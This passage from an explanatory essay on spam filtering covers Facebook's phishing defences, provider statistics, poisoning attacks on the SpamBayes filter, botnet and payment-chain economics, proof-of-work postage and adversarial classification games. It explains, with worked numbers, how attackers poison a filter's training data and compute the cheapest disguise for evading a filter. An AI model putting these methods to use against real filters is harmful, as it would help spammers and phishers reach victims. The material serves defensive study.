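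Speed mattered especially because phishing on Facebook could grow exponentially. Each stolen account gave the phisher more friends to write to, and people trusted messages from friends. Stein and colleagues show one attack that began with a few accounts and spread until the system detected it in the eighth hour. An attack that sent 1,000 messages in its first hour, with an hourly volume that doubled each hour, would send 255,000 messages in eight hours but only 15,000 in four, so halving the response time would prevent 94% of them.

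Facebook hid its response from attackers to lengthen the Defense phase. A suspected phisher could still see the messages he had sent, but his victims couldn't, so checking with his own test accounts might mislead him about whether the messages were getting through.

To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook preferred signals that were hard for attackers to change. In a 2011 talk called *Protecting the Graph*, Stein said, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" In an earlier phishing campaign, for example, the phishers began with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, they inserted punctuation, formatting tags and images. Facebook then also began using users' spam reports and the senders' IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). The phishers had changed the text with very little effort, but to change their IP addresses they needed botnets or networks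 of relay computers around the world.

Phishers eventually got these, so even a signal that is hard for attackers to get around doesn't stay useful forever. IP addresses also didn't help against malware on a victim's own computer, which sends messages from the same address as the owner. For those attacks, Facebook relied mainly on the victim's friends marking the messages as spam.

Facebook's own engineers wrote *Facebook Immune System*, which gives no overall detection rate or comparison with an older system, so it is more useful for understanding the design than for judging the results. *Deep Entity Classification*, a later paper from the company, describes a newer system for finding abusive accounts and still lists finding features that resist manipulation and getting enough labelled data among its challenges. The system derives more than 20,000 features for each account from the network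 around it, which an abuser can't change as easily as their own profile.

A service can also partly make up for the delay before a filter update. Facebook sent clicks on links through a checking page called Linkshim, so it could warn users about links it identified as malicious after delivering the message. Gmail has used a similar check and has also delayed suspicious messages for closer analysis. According to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Gmail delayed less than 0.05% of messages.

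### What Google and Microsoft report

Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Wen, a Google senior director, gave this figure in December 2024, and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeated it for phishing and malware. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. The announcements don't explain how Google counts bad messages that nobody recognises.

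Ten million blocked messages a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of the total, about 14 million bad messages a day still get through. Gmail has more than 3 billion users, according to *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle your email inbox* (Munis, 2026), so the average user would receive about one every seven months. But a phishing campaign that gets through can still reach many people, and a blocking rate averaged over all spam doesn't show how long a new campaign gets through before Gmail responds.

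Wen also says that the new language model blocks 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% can't stop another 20% of all spam, so the figure is probably measured against a smaller set, as with the 38% improvement Google reported for RETVec. He adds that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. User reports at least reflect what reached people, though people can report only the scams they recognise. Wen expected a second wave as attackers adjusted.

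Updating a filter to keep up with attackers can cause it to block legitimate email. According to Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432*, an updated rule for detecting bad links may have quarantined legitimate messages in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations, between 5 and 12 February 2026. Microsoft blamed "ever-evolving criteria" for identifying suspicious email, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*.

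Exchange Online had made similar mistakes the year before. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, a machine-learning model flagged legitimate emails from Adobe for two days in April 2025 because they resembled spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that a model began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam the next day, and that Microsoft didn't fix this until early May.

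These incidents complicate the case for updating filters quickly, though we can't infer Microsoft's usual false positive rate from them. A hasty update is worthwhile if it makes few mistakes and the operator corrects them quickly. The mistakes in February 2026 lasted a week and affected people who had nothing to do with any attack.

On 24 January 2026, an overload disrupted Gmail's spam checking for almost five hours. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), the service delivered messages it hadn't fully checked, with a warning banner, and delays were generally ten minutes or less. Google accepted a higher risk of spam to avoid holding up everybody's legitimate mail.

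### Training on the attacker's messages

Retraining also lets attackers change the filter itself, because the spam they send may become part of its next training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its user switches it off, letting all spam through. The attacker can choose the text of his emails but not the headers, and the user correctly labels them as spam.

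In a *dictionary attack*, each email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. When SpamBayes trains on these emails, the words become evidence of spam. Before an adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes gives each word the score

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that does.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "turbine" occurs in 20 of the legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 101 spams that all contain "turbine". Once the filter trains on them, s, the fraction of spams containing the word, rises to 101/5,101, or 1.98%, while h, the fraction of legitimate emails containing it, stays at 0.4%. The word's score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a word that occurs in 1,000 of the legitimate emails would raise its score only to 0.09. The attack therefore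 most affects words that are less common in legitimate email, including the professional jargon that Graham thought would protect personal filters.

Nelson and colleagues tried the attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, using the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers thought most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate.

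The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack because, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, the emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on message length or a larger training set would make the attack harder. An attacker would need to get about a million of these emails into a training set of 100 million messages to reach 1%.

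A *focused attack* needs less text because it aims to block one particular email. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam full of its competitors' names and products, so that the filter blocks the competitors' bids. The tests used 20 target emails, a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

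Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. One, *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect one, and compares how many mistakes the two versions make on 50 others. It repeats this with five different samples and discards the message if including it causes too many extra mistakes. Every dictionary email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. RONI could therefore reject all the dictionary emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spams in the test.

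RONI couldn't distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam, because focused attacks target a message that hasn't arrived yet, and tests on old mail may not reveal the harm. It also trains several small filters for every message it checks, which would take a lot of computation at a large service. An attacker might evade it by spreading the dictionary over many shorter emails, each of which does less harm.

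The *dynamic threshold* defence keeps the attacker's emails in the training data but adjusts the scores at which SpamBayes labels a message legitimate, unsure or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The defence trains the filter on half the messages, scores the other half and uses the results to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set. Users would have had to sort most of their spam by hand, so the attacker would still have achieved much of his aim.

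### How long a trick stays useful

Retraining limits how long an attacker can profit from one trick. Suppose he sends messages at a constant rate, the service takes T hours to stop each new trick, and he then takes M hours to find another. His messages get through for

T / (T + M)

of the time. If T is 2 and M is 6, that is 25%. Cutting the service's response time to one hour reduces it to 14%. Leaving the response time at two hours but making the attacker take 18 hours to find a new trick reduces it to 10%, which is why Facebook cared so much about signals that are expensive to change.

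An operator can estimate T from past attacks, but the next attack may take longer to recognise. M can also shrink. If a program produces a working disguise every 15 minutes and the service still takes two hours to stop each one, the attacker gets through 89% of the time. The service can avoid this by recognising the campaign from something the program doesn't change, such as the link or the sending computers.

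The clock for T also starts only when somebody notices the attack, which may never happen with a phishing email sent to one employee.

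## Cutting off the spammers' income

A spammer keeps looking for new tricks only while his messages make money. Defenders can therefore also try to reduce his profit, by making messages more expensive to send or sales harder to complete. These measures don't depend on the wording of the spam, because a spammer who replaces every word of an advertisement still has to reach people and, if he sells something, collect payment.

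### What one botnet earned

A spammer's profit is

messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who buy × margin per sale − costs

Outsiders long had only anecdotes about what share of spam recipients buy. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this share in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. A few master servers issued the spam texts and address lists. Infected computers called workers fetched these and sent the spam. Other infected computers, called proxies, relayed instructions to the workers and delivery reports back to the master servers.

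The researchers infected eight of their own machines with Storm and let them act as proxies. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign came through, their software replaced the links to the spammers' shop with links to a copy the researchers had built. Visitors could fill a basket but got an error message when they clicked "Checkout". The researchers counted each such click as a sale and never asked for a name or card number. They argued that this created no extra spam, because the workers would otherwise have taken the same instructions from another proxy.

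The table shows the results for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Clicks on "Checkout" | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, and all but one contained male-enhancement products.

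A mail server may accept a message and then put it in the junk folder, so the researchers added their own test accounts to the address lists to see how often this happened. Gmail put about 68 of every million pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about 17, and Hotmail none. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, so their users may have made many of the purchases.

The eight proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. If the rest of the network made sales at the same rate, the campaign would have brought in about $9,500 on an active day, or $3.5 million a year. That is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security expert at IBM said Storm was making. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 sales, a count consistent with a true average anywhere from about 19 to 40. Some of the buyers' card payments might also have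 failed. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply these figures to other campaigns.

### The break-even point

Storm's pharmacy campaign probably worked on commission, with the shop keeping about half of each sale. The sender's share of an average basket would then be $48.78. Hiring a botnet to send spam cost just under $80 per million messages, or about $27,800 for this campaign. The profit would have been

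347.6 million × 0.238 × (28 / 82.7 million) × $48.78 − $27,800 ≈ −$26,400

Sending would have had to be about twenty times cheaper for the sender to break even. Since Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy campaign's addresses had almost the same mix of mail domains as those in the campaign that spread Storm itself, which only the owners would have run. If the owners also ran the pharmacy campaign, their main cost would have been wages for a team that the researchers guessed was two or three good programmers.

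Suppose these wages and other fixed costs came to $500,000 a year. The next table gives the owners' profit for different shares of messages accepted by mail servers, if nothing else changes. The last column shows the most that a spammer without a botnet could pay for sending.

| Share accepted | Income per year | Profit per year | Break-even price per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% | $1,750,000 | $1,250,000 | $3.93 |
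| 11.9% | $875,000 | $375,000 | $1.97 |
| 6.8% | $500,000 | $0 | $1.12 |
| 2.38% | $175,000 | −$325,000 | $0.39 |

Halving deliveries cuts the spammer's profit by 70%, because the fixed costs stay the same. An imperfect filter can therefore put a spammer out of business, as long as enough other mail services also block his messages.

A botnet's owners can respond by sending more messages, since extra ones cost them very little. But the campaign was already mailing many people repeatedly. Its 347.6 million messages went to 213.8 million different addresses, and someone who has ignored one advertisement is probably less likely to respond to the next.

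At these prices, the roughly 69,000 messages used to test the filter in Lowd and Meek's strongest good-word attack would cost less than $6 to send, so the risk of being noticed probably matters more to a spammer than the expense.

### From the message to the bank

A sale also depends on many businesses that have nothing to do with email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced these businesses to find which kind would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods or software. These sites used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 *affiliate programmes*, which run the shops, take the payments, arrange the shipping and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

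One email offering Viagra shows how international the chain was. A botnet called Grum sent it on 27 October. The link led to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier, with a name server in China and a website in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days after the researchers placed an order, a package arrived from Chennai in India.

The researchers tried to make 120 purchases. The card issuer authorised 76 of these, and 56 were settled, meaning the money was transferred. All but seven of the settled orders arrived. The sellers had good reason to deliver, because disappointed customers could reclaim their money through the card company and wouldn't order again.

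Levchenko and colleagues identified the sellers' banks from the payment records and found only 13 for the 76 authorised purchases. Sites in the same programme almost always used the same bank, so the researchers assigned a bank to each domain and weighted the domains by how much spam advertised them. By this weighting, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. This figure is a share of the advertising for three kinds of product, not of all spam or of the money spent.

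The table compares the banks with two other links in the chain.

| Link | Share of the largest provider | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Company registering the domain | almost 40% | under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Company hosting the website | over 10% | $5 to $200 per 1,000 hijacked computers |
| Seller's bank | over 60% | set-up fees and a delay of days or weeks |

When the researchers placed more orders four months later, many programmes had changed banks, but nearly all had moved to others in the same small group. Only one new bank had appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to these banks. The issuers could update the list of banks with a few undercover purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account.

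### What happened when accounts closed

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit of its product and report the sale to the card company, which then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine.

Losing an account was expensive for a seller. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. If a seller took in $1 million a month, the bank would hold $300,000 to $600,000 at any time, and he could lose all of it when the account closed.

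McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of the 676 orders they attempted, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners. In all but a few cases, the account complained about disappeared within 30 days.

The researchers then looked at their next purchase from each programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

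| Next purchase | Account had no complaint | Account had a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| None succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but the share that stopped taking payments was nearly the same with or without a complaint. No later purchase succeeded for 6 of 16 software accounts after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Pharmacy accounts differed, at 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints seem to have interrupted the pharmacies' business rather than ended it. The numbers are small, brand owners didn't choose their targets at random, and some accounts in the middle column may have closed under other kinds of pressure.

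The software sellers suffered more because one large manufacturer complained about all of them and kept complaining about each new account. In November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Somebody wrote on a Russian forum, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this software). A week later the same person wrote that all the programmes had closed. In fact two programmes kept their banks, but McCoy and colleagues also found that many more of their own orders for software were failing. They concluded that closing occasional accounts raises a seller's costs, but that putting him out of business takes persistence.

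### Sellers with filters of their own

The complaints relied on undercover purchases, so sellers tried to recognise undercover buyers. Over the two years, fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned the researchers to check their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a credit card, and one began asking for a prescription. Like spam filters, these checks had false positives. After one programme started demanding identification from new customers, a spammer who advertised for it complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

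Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining, because only a brand's owner could object to counterfeits of it. Some pharmacies likewise replaced the name Viagra with that of its active ingredient, "sildenafil citrate". This would also remove a word that filters can use to detect the advertisement, but many American customers might not recognize the new name.

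Sellers also disguised what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right one. By the middle of 2012, about 70% had a wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics or grocery stores. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Using a wrong code was risky because Visa could impose large fines, and banks often closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

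Finally, some sellers tried to do without card payments. Pharmacies turned to Western Union, bank transfers and cash on delivery, and software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts the software sellers' attempts failed. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which cards brought in over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue, which means few of its customers were used to paying any other way.

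Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that closing payment accounts could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. This is useless against senders who don't need a card account. Share promoters profit on the stock market, extortionists can demand cryptocurrency, and some phishers use stolen passwords to take the money themselves.

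### Postage paid in computing time

Charging senders for each message would also make spam less profitable. A fee of a tenth of a cent per message would add $1,000 to the cost of sending a million, which is over 250 times what Storm's campaign could have paid for that many. But charging real money would require a worldwide system for collecting it.

*Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) suggested requiring the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, with the recipient's computer checking the answer. Someone writing a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would not have enough computing time to send messages in bulk.

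The puzzle must be much harder to solve than to check. One proposed puzzle is to find a square root modulo a prime number, where only remainders after division by that prime count. Suppose the prime is 23 and the message produces the number 13. For a prime like this one, the sender can find the root by raising 13 to the power (23 + 1) / 4 = 6 and taking the remainder, which is also 6. The recipient checks the answer by squaring it, since 6² = 36 leaves a remainder of 13. With a prime of 1,000 binary digits, the sender needs roughly a thousand or more multiplications, while the recipient needs one.

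Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be, first to make spam unprofitable and then to hold back a spammer who solves them on hijacked computers. The two answers were similar, and Laurie and Clayton compared them with records of real email from a large internet provider.

They consider limits of 1,750 and 250 messages a day for each computer in their slides. A computer working around the clock reaches these limits if each puzzle takes about 49 or 346 seconds. Only 0.13% of legitimate senders sent more than 1,750 messages in a day, and 1.56% sent more than 250. But people send most of their mail in working hours, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night. The limits come to about 73 and 11 messages an hour, which 1% and 13% of legitimate senders exceeded. Some of these senders were mailing lists, which recipients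 could exempt, but many ordinary senders would have had to wait for their computers to catch up.

Later figures suggest that the puzzles would still have reduced spam considerably. In 2008, according to Kanich and colleagues, one blocklist contained 4 to 6 million addresses that had recently sent spam, and an industry estimate put all spam at over 120 billion messages a day. If there were five million hijacked computers, 49-second puzzles would have limited them to 8.75 billion messages a day and 346-second puzzles to 1.25 billion, a cut of at least 93%. But Laurie and Clayton aimed to reduce spam to 1% of email, and spammers could have sent their remaining messages to the people most likely to buy.

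Supporters of computational postage replied that not every sender has to do the same amount of computation. To reduce false positives, Adam Back, who developed a puzzle system called Hashcash, used solved puzzles as evidence that a message was legitimate, but did not require them from every sender. He also noted that one proposed system would require postage only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, agreed that this might change the calculation, but thought the figures showed that puzzles could not be a complete solution.

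In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that look like spam to a filter. This would spare most legitimate senders, but it would also bring back the filter's weaknesses, because a spammer who pads his message with words common in legitimate mail would have to do less computation.

Camp and Liu instead based the difficulty of the puzzle on the sender's record. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, they noted that most computers never send mail directly, and that a computer that suddenly starts is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Their scheme would therefore give new senders hard puzzles and senders with a good record easy ones. This answers much of Laurie and Clayton's objection, but the scheme then relies mostly on the record to separate spammers from other senders.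 A mail service with reliable records can use them to block or delay mail without any puzzles, and large services do this in practice.

### Making a good name expensive

A record is useful only if a spammer can't borrow someone else's. Email originally let anybody write any address in the "From" line, so mail services have added three checks:

- *SPF*: the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
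- *DKIM*: the sending server adds a digital signature, which the recipient's server checks with a key published by the domain.
- *DMARC*: the domain that passes one of these checks must match the one in the "From" line, and its owner can ask other services to reject messages that fail.

None of these checks depends on the wording, and a spammer can pass all three with his own domain. They stop him from using a bank's exact domain, although he can still register one that looks similar. They also tie his messages to his own domain, so complaints about one message count against the next. When the domain's record gets too bad, he has to buy another and start again.

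This adds to his cost per message:

price of a new identity / messages he can send before services block it

If a domain costs $1 and services block it after a million messages, it adds only $1 to the cost of sending a million. If they block it after 100,000, it adds $10 per million, well above the $3.93 that Storm's campaign could have afforded. A legitimate company pays for its domain once and uses it for years, so the cost falls mainly on senders whose domains keep getting blocked. Computational postage lacks this advantage because it requires every sender to do work for every message. Among honest senders, the burden of domain reputation falls on newcomers, who have no record yet and may find their first messages in the spam folder.

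Storm's computers were also blocklisted quickly. Of 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blocklist. Most of those were already listed when they received their instructions, and half of the others were added within about an hour and a half. Deliveries to most mail domains then fell, though other defences may have contributed. But Storm's owners could replace the computers without buying new ones. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the botnet's own spam could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 more every day.

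Spammers can also use a respected service's accounts, which they create in bulk or buy. Google (2015) studied the steps needed to register accounts in bulk and used the results to make its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. The higher price matters more to a bulk spammer than to a phisher targeting one valuable victim.

In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began to require all three checks from bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from advertising with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, which allows at most 14 complaints for a mailing of 5,000. Rewording a message helps a spammer meet these requirements only if it makes fewer people complain.

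Google has since reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. This shows that the rules changed how people send mail, but it doesn't measure how much spam they prevented, because the reduction counts newsletters and spammers that set up authentication as well as spammers that gave up.

### When writing costs almost nothing

None of these measures has ended spam. Google says Gmail still blocks about 14 billion spam messages a day. This figure can't be compared directly with the estimate of 120 billion worldwide in 2008, because it covers only one service and nobody knows exactly what either figure leaves out.

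Language models have made writing cheaper, but writing was already a tiny part of the cost of bulk spam. Storm's owners wrote a template once, and the workers filled it with different words and subject lines for each recipient. The personalised messages in the phishing experiment cost three cents each. At that price, a seller who earns $48.78 per sale needs one buyer for every 1,626 messages to break even. Storm's campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million. Personalisation nearly tripled the clicks in the experiment, but the pill seller would need more than seven thousand times as many sales per message.

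Varying the text without researching each person is much cheaper. Suppose a message is 300 tokens long and a model's output costs 40 cents per million tokens. A different text for every recipient would cost $120 per million messages, still too much for Storm's campaign. But a spammer who sent each text to 1,000 people would need only 1,000 versions of his advertisement per million messages, which would cost 12 cents. He would still need a domain that mail services hadn't blocked and a bank willing to take his customers' payments.

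## A filter that computes the spammer's best reply

Blocklists and closed bank accounts raise a spammer's costs whatever he writes. Disguising a message also has drawbacks for him, because each word he adds or replaces makes the advertisement longer or less persuasive. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built a filter that takes these drawbacks into account. At the time, people usually repaired a filter by hand after each new trick. Dalvi and colleagues wanted a program to work out the spammer's next disguise in advance and allow for it.

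### What each side gains and pays

They describe filtering as a game in which each player has a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for him. The filter's operator gets 1 for every correct decision, −1 for every spam delivered, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for every legitimate message blocked. With a penalty of 10, blocking a legitimate message leaves him 11 worse off than delivering it, and delivering a spam leaves him 2 worse off than blocking it. He should therefore block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 11 to 2.

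The spammer gets 20 for every spam that arrives and nothing for one that doesn't, minus the cost of his changes. Dalvi and colleagues tried three sets of rules for him:

- he adds words, at a cost of 1 each;
- he adds words, at a cost of 0.1 per letter;
- he replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, at a cost of 1 each.

Since a delivery is worth 20 to the spammer, he will add or replace at most 20 words, or add at most 200 letters. The model accounts for the payload only through these costs, which stop him from changing a message so much that it no longer sells anything.

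### The cheapest disguise

Suppose the spammer knows every weight in a naive Bayes filter and wants to get a blocked message below the spam threshold with the least effort. If every word takes the same effort to add, he starts with the word that lowers the spam score most and works down the list until the message passes. If some words take more effort than others, this method may not find the set that takes the least effort.

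For example, suppose a message is 8 points over the threshold. Adding "syntax" removes 7 points and costs 0.6, while "verb" and "noun" each remove 4 points and cost 0.4. "Syntax" removes the most points per letter, but it isn't enough by itself, and adding either of the other words brings the cost to 1.0. "Verb" and "noun" together remove the required 8 points at a cost of 0.8.

This is a version of the *knapsack problem*, in which someone has to choose the best combination of items with different sizes and values. No known method solves every case quickly, but rounding the scores to whole points makes it manageable. Let C(i, g) be the lowest cost of removing g points using only the first i words on a list. If word i costs cᵢ and removes rᵢ points, then

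C(i, g) = the smaller of C(i − 1, g) and cᵢ + C(i − 1, g − rᵢ)

The first option leaves word i out and the second adds it. In the example, leaving out "syntax" costs 0.8, and adding it costs 0.6 plus 0.4 for removing the last point. The program stores each answer so it never solves the same smaller problem twice, a technique called *dynamic programming*. If the lowest-cost disguise costs less than 20, the spammer uses it. Otherwise he leaves the message unchanged.

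### From the disguise back to the original

The new filter uses the same calculation in reverse. For any message m that arrives, it asks which original spams the spammer would have turned into m, and adds up their probabilities:

P(m arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every original x that the spammer would send as m

The sum includes m itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, on the assumption that honest senders don't disguise anything.

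In this invented example, the filters check for only three words. "Pills" occurs in 80% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail, while "lunch" and "meeting" each occur in 10% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. Half of all messages are spam. The spammer can add words, but each added letter reduces the spammer's payoff by 0.1. The table covers the messages that contain "pills". Both filters deliver all other messages.

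| Words in the message | Legitimate mail | Spam before disguise | Odds of spam, ordinary filter | Spam after disguise | Odds of spam, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 1.5% | 64.8% | 43.2 | 0% | 0 |
| pills, lunch | 1.5% | 7.2% | 4.8 | 72.0% | 48.0 |
| pills, meeting | 1.5% | 7.2% | 4.8 | 7.2% | 4.8 |
| pills, lunch, meeting | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.5 |

The ordinary filter blocks only messages with "pills" alone, since the odds for the other combinations are below 5.5. Adding either innocent word would get the spam through, and the spammer would choose "lunch" because it is shorter. The new filter therefore counts all the plain "pills" spam as "pills, lunch". This raises the odds for that combination to 48, so the filter blocks it. It delivers "pills" alone because it calculates that no spammer would send such obvious spam undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that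 disguises can reduce false positives in this way.

A real filter uses thousands of words, so it can't check every original message the spammer might have started from. But the spammer's best disguise contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must get the message blocked again, which rules out most candidates. Dalvi and colleagues found it sufficient to count the originals that differed from the message by a single change, which took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

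### Results on a linguists' mailing list

They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that the list had received. The table shows how many of the spams each filter missed when the penalty for a false positive was 10.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that allows for the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
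| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 letters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add up to 20 words, every spam got past ordinary naive Bayes. Under the same attack, the new filter missed one fewer spam than the ordinary filter had missed with no disguise. The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, none in the added-word test and one in the synonym test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Synonyms helped the spammer less than added words did against the ordinary filter, probably because many words have few substitutes, but the new filter was also worse at allowing for synonyms.

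Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated spammer the filter's weights, which made his job much easier than a real spammer's. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to send thousands of test messages to find good words. The legitimate mail in the test also came from a linguistics list, whose unusual vocabulary probably made good words more effective. More importantly, the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the new filter assumed he would.

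### When the spammer does something else

Lowd and Meek objected the following year that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the original filter and an optimal strategy, yet knows nothing about the adjustments to the filter.

The three-word example shows how much depends on these assumptions. A spammer who learns about the new filter can get "pills" through with no disguise. One who has never heard of it may get through by accident, either by adding "meeting" when "lunch" is the better choice or by adding both words to be safe. The last mistake matters for larger filters too. If a spammer adds so many good words that removing any one of them would still leave the message below the threshold, the message can't be the best disguise for any original, because fewer words would have been enough. The formula then has no disguised originals to count, and the new filter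 delivers the message just as naive Bayes would. A careless spammer who adds a hundred good words to every message could therefore do better than one who calculates the best disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that neither side would know the other's costs exactly, but thought each could make a rough guess. Valuing a delivery at 20 may be reasonable for a pill advertisement but far too low for a phishing email that could bring the sender $50,000.

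The list of permitted moves is a more serious restriction. A filter designed for added words will not connect "V1agra" with "Viagra", or a picture with the text it replaced. The model also assumes that every spammer starts with an original message and incurs a penalty for changing it. The penalty does not apply to a spammer who is willing to write a completely different advertisement, and if the new text is unlike anything in the training data, there is no original for the filter to trace it back to.

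Finally, the filter has to learn from spam that nobody has disguised yet. The experiment had such spam because the researchers added the disguises themselves. A mail service collects spam from people who have been trying to evade its filters for years, so its estimate of undisguised spam would already include earlier disguises.

### Good words that went in and out of use

A spammer who notices the new filter will respond to it, and the operator can then respond to him. Ideally, the two would reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues didn't try to compute one because there are too many possible filters. With three words there are eight possible messages, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide which to block. With ten words there are 1,024 messages and about 10³⁰⁸ possible filters.

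Instead, they simulated many rounds of the contest in which the spammer adds words. In each round, the spammer trained an ordinary naive Bayes filter to imitate the current filter's decisions and disguised his messages against this copy. The new filter then took the disguise into account. The new filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the operator's average utility kept alternating between two values.

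The good words caused this. Suppose "syntax" is one of the best good words in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages, and a filter trained on those messages no longer treats it as innocent. In the second round, spammers switch to other words, so the next filter treats "syntax" as innocent again, and spammers return to it in the third round.

Each copy learned only from the latest round's messages, which probably contributed to the cycle. A filter also trained on older spam might have kept treating "syntax" as a sign of spam, though Dalvi and colleagues didn't report testing this. Operators who train their filters only on recent mail may face the same problem.

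The cycle may also mean that no single fixed filter can be the answer. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found that in their model the defender has to choose at random among several filters at equilibrium. An attacker can learn the probabilities by testing, but at equilibrium this knowledge doesn't help him. When caught, their attacker incurs a fixed penalty but keeps his profit. This assumption fits a malicious app that sells copies before its removal better than an email blocked before anyone reads it.

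### Letting one side commit first

Other researchers replaced the endless series of replies with a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The results depend on which player goes first.

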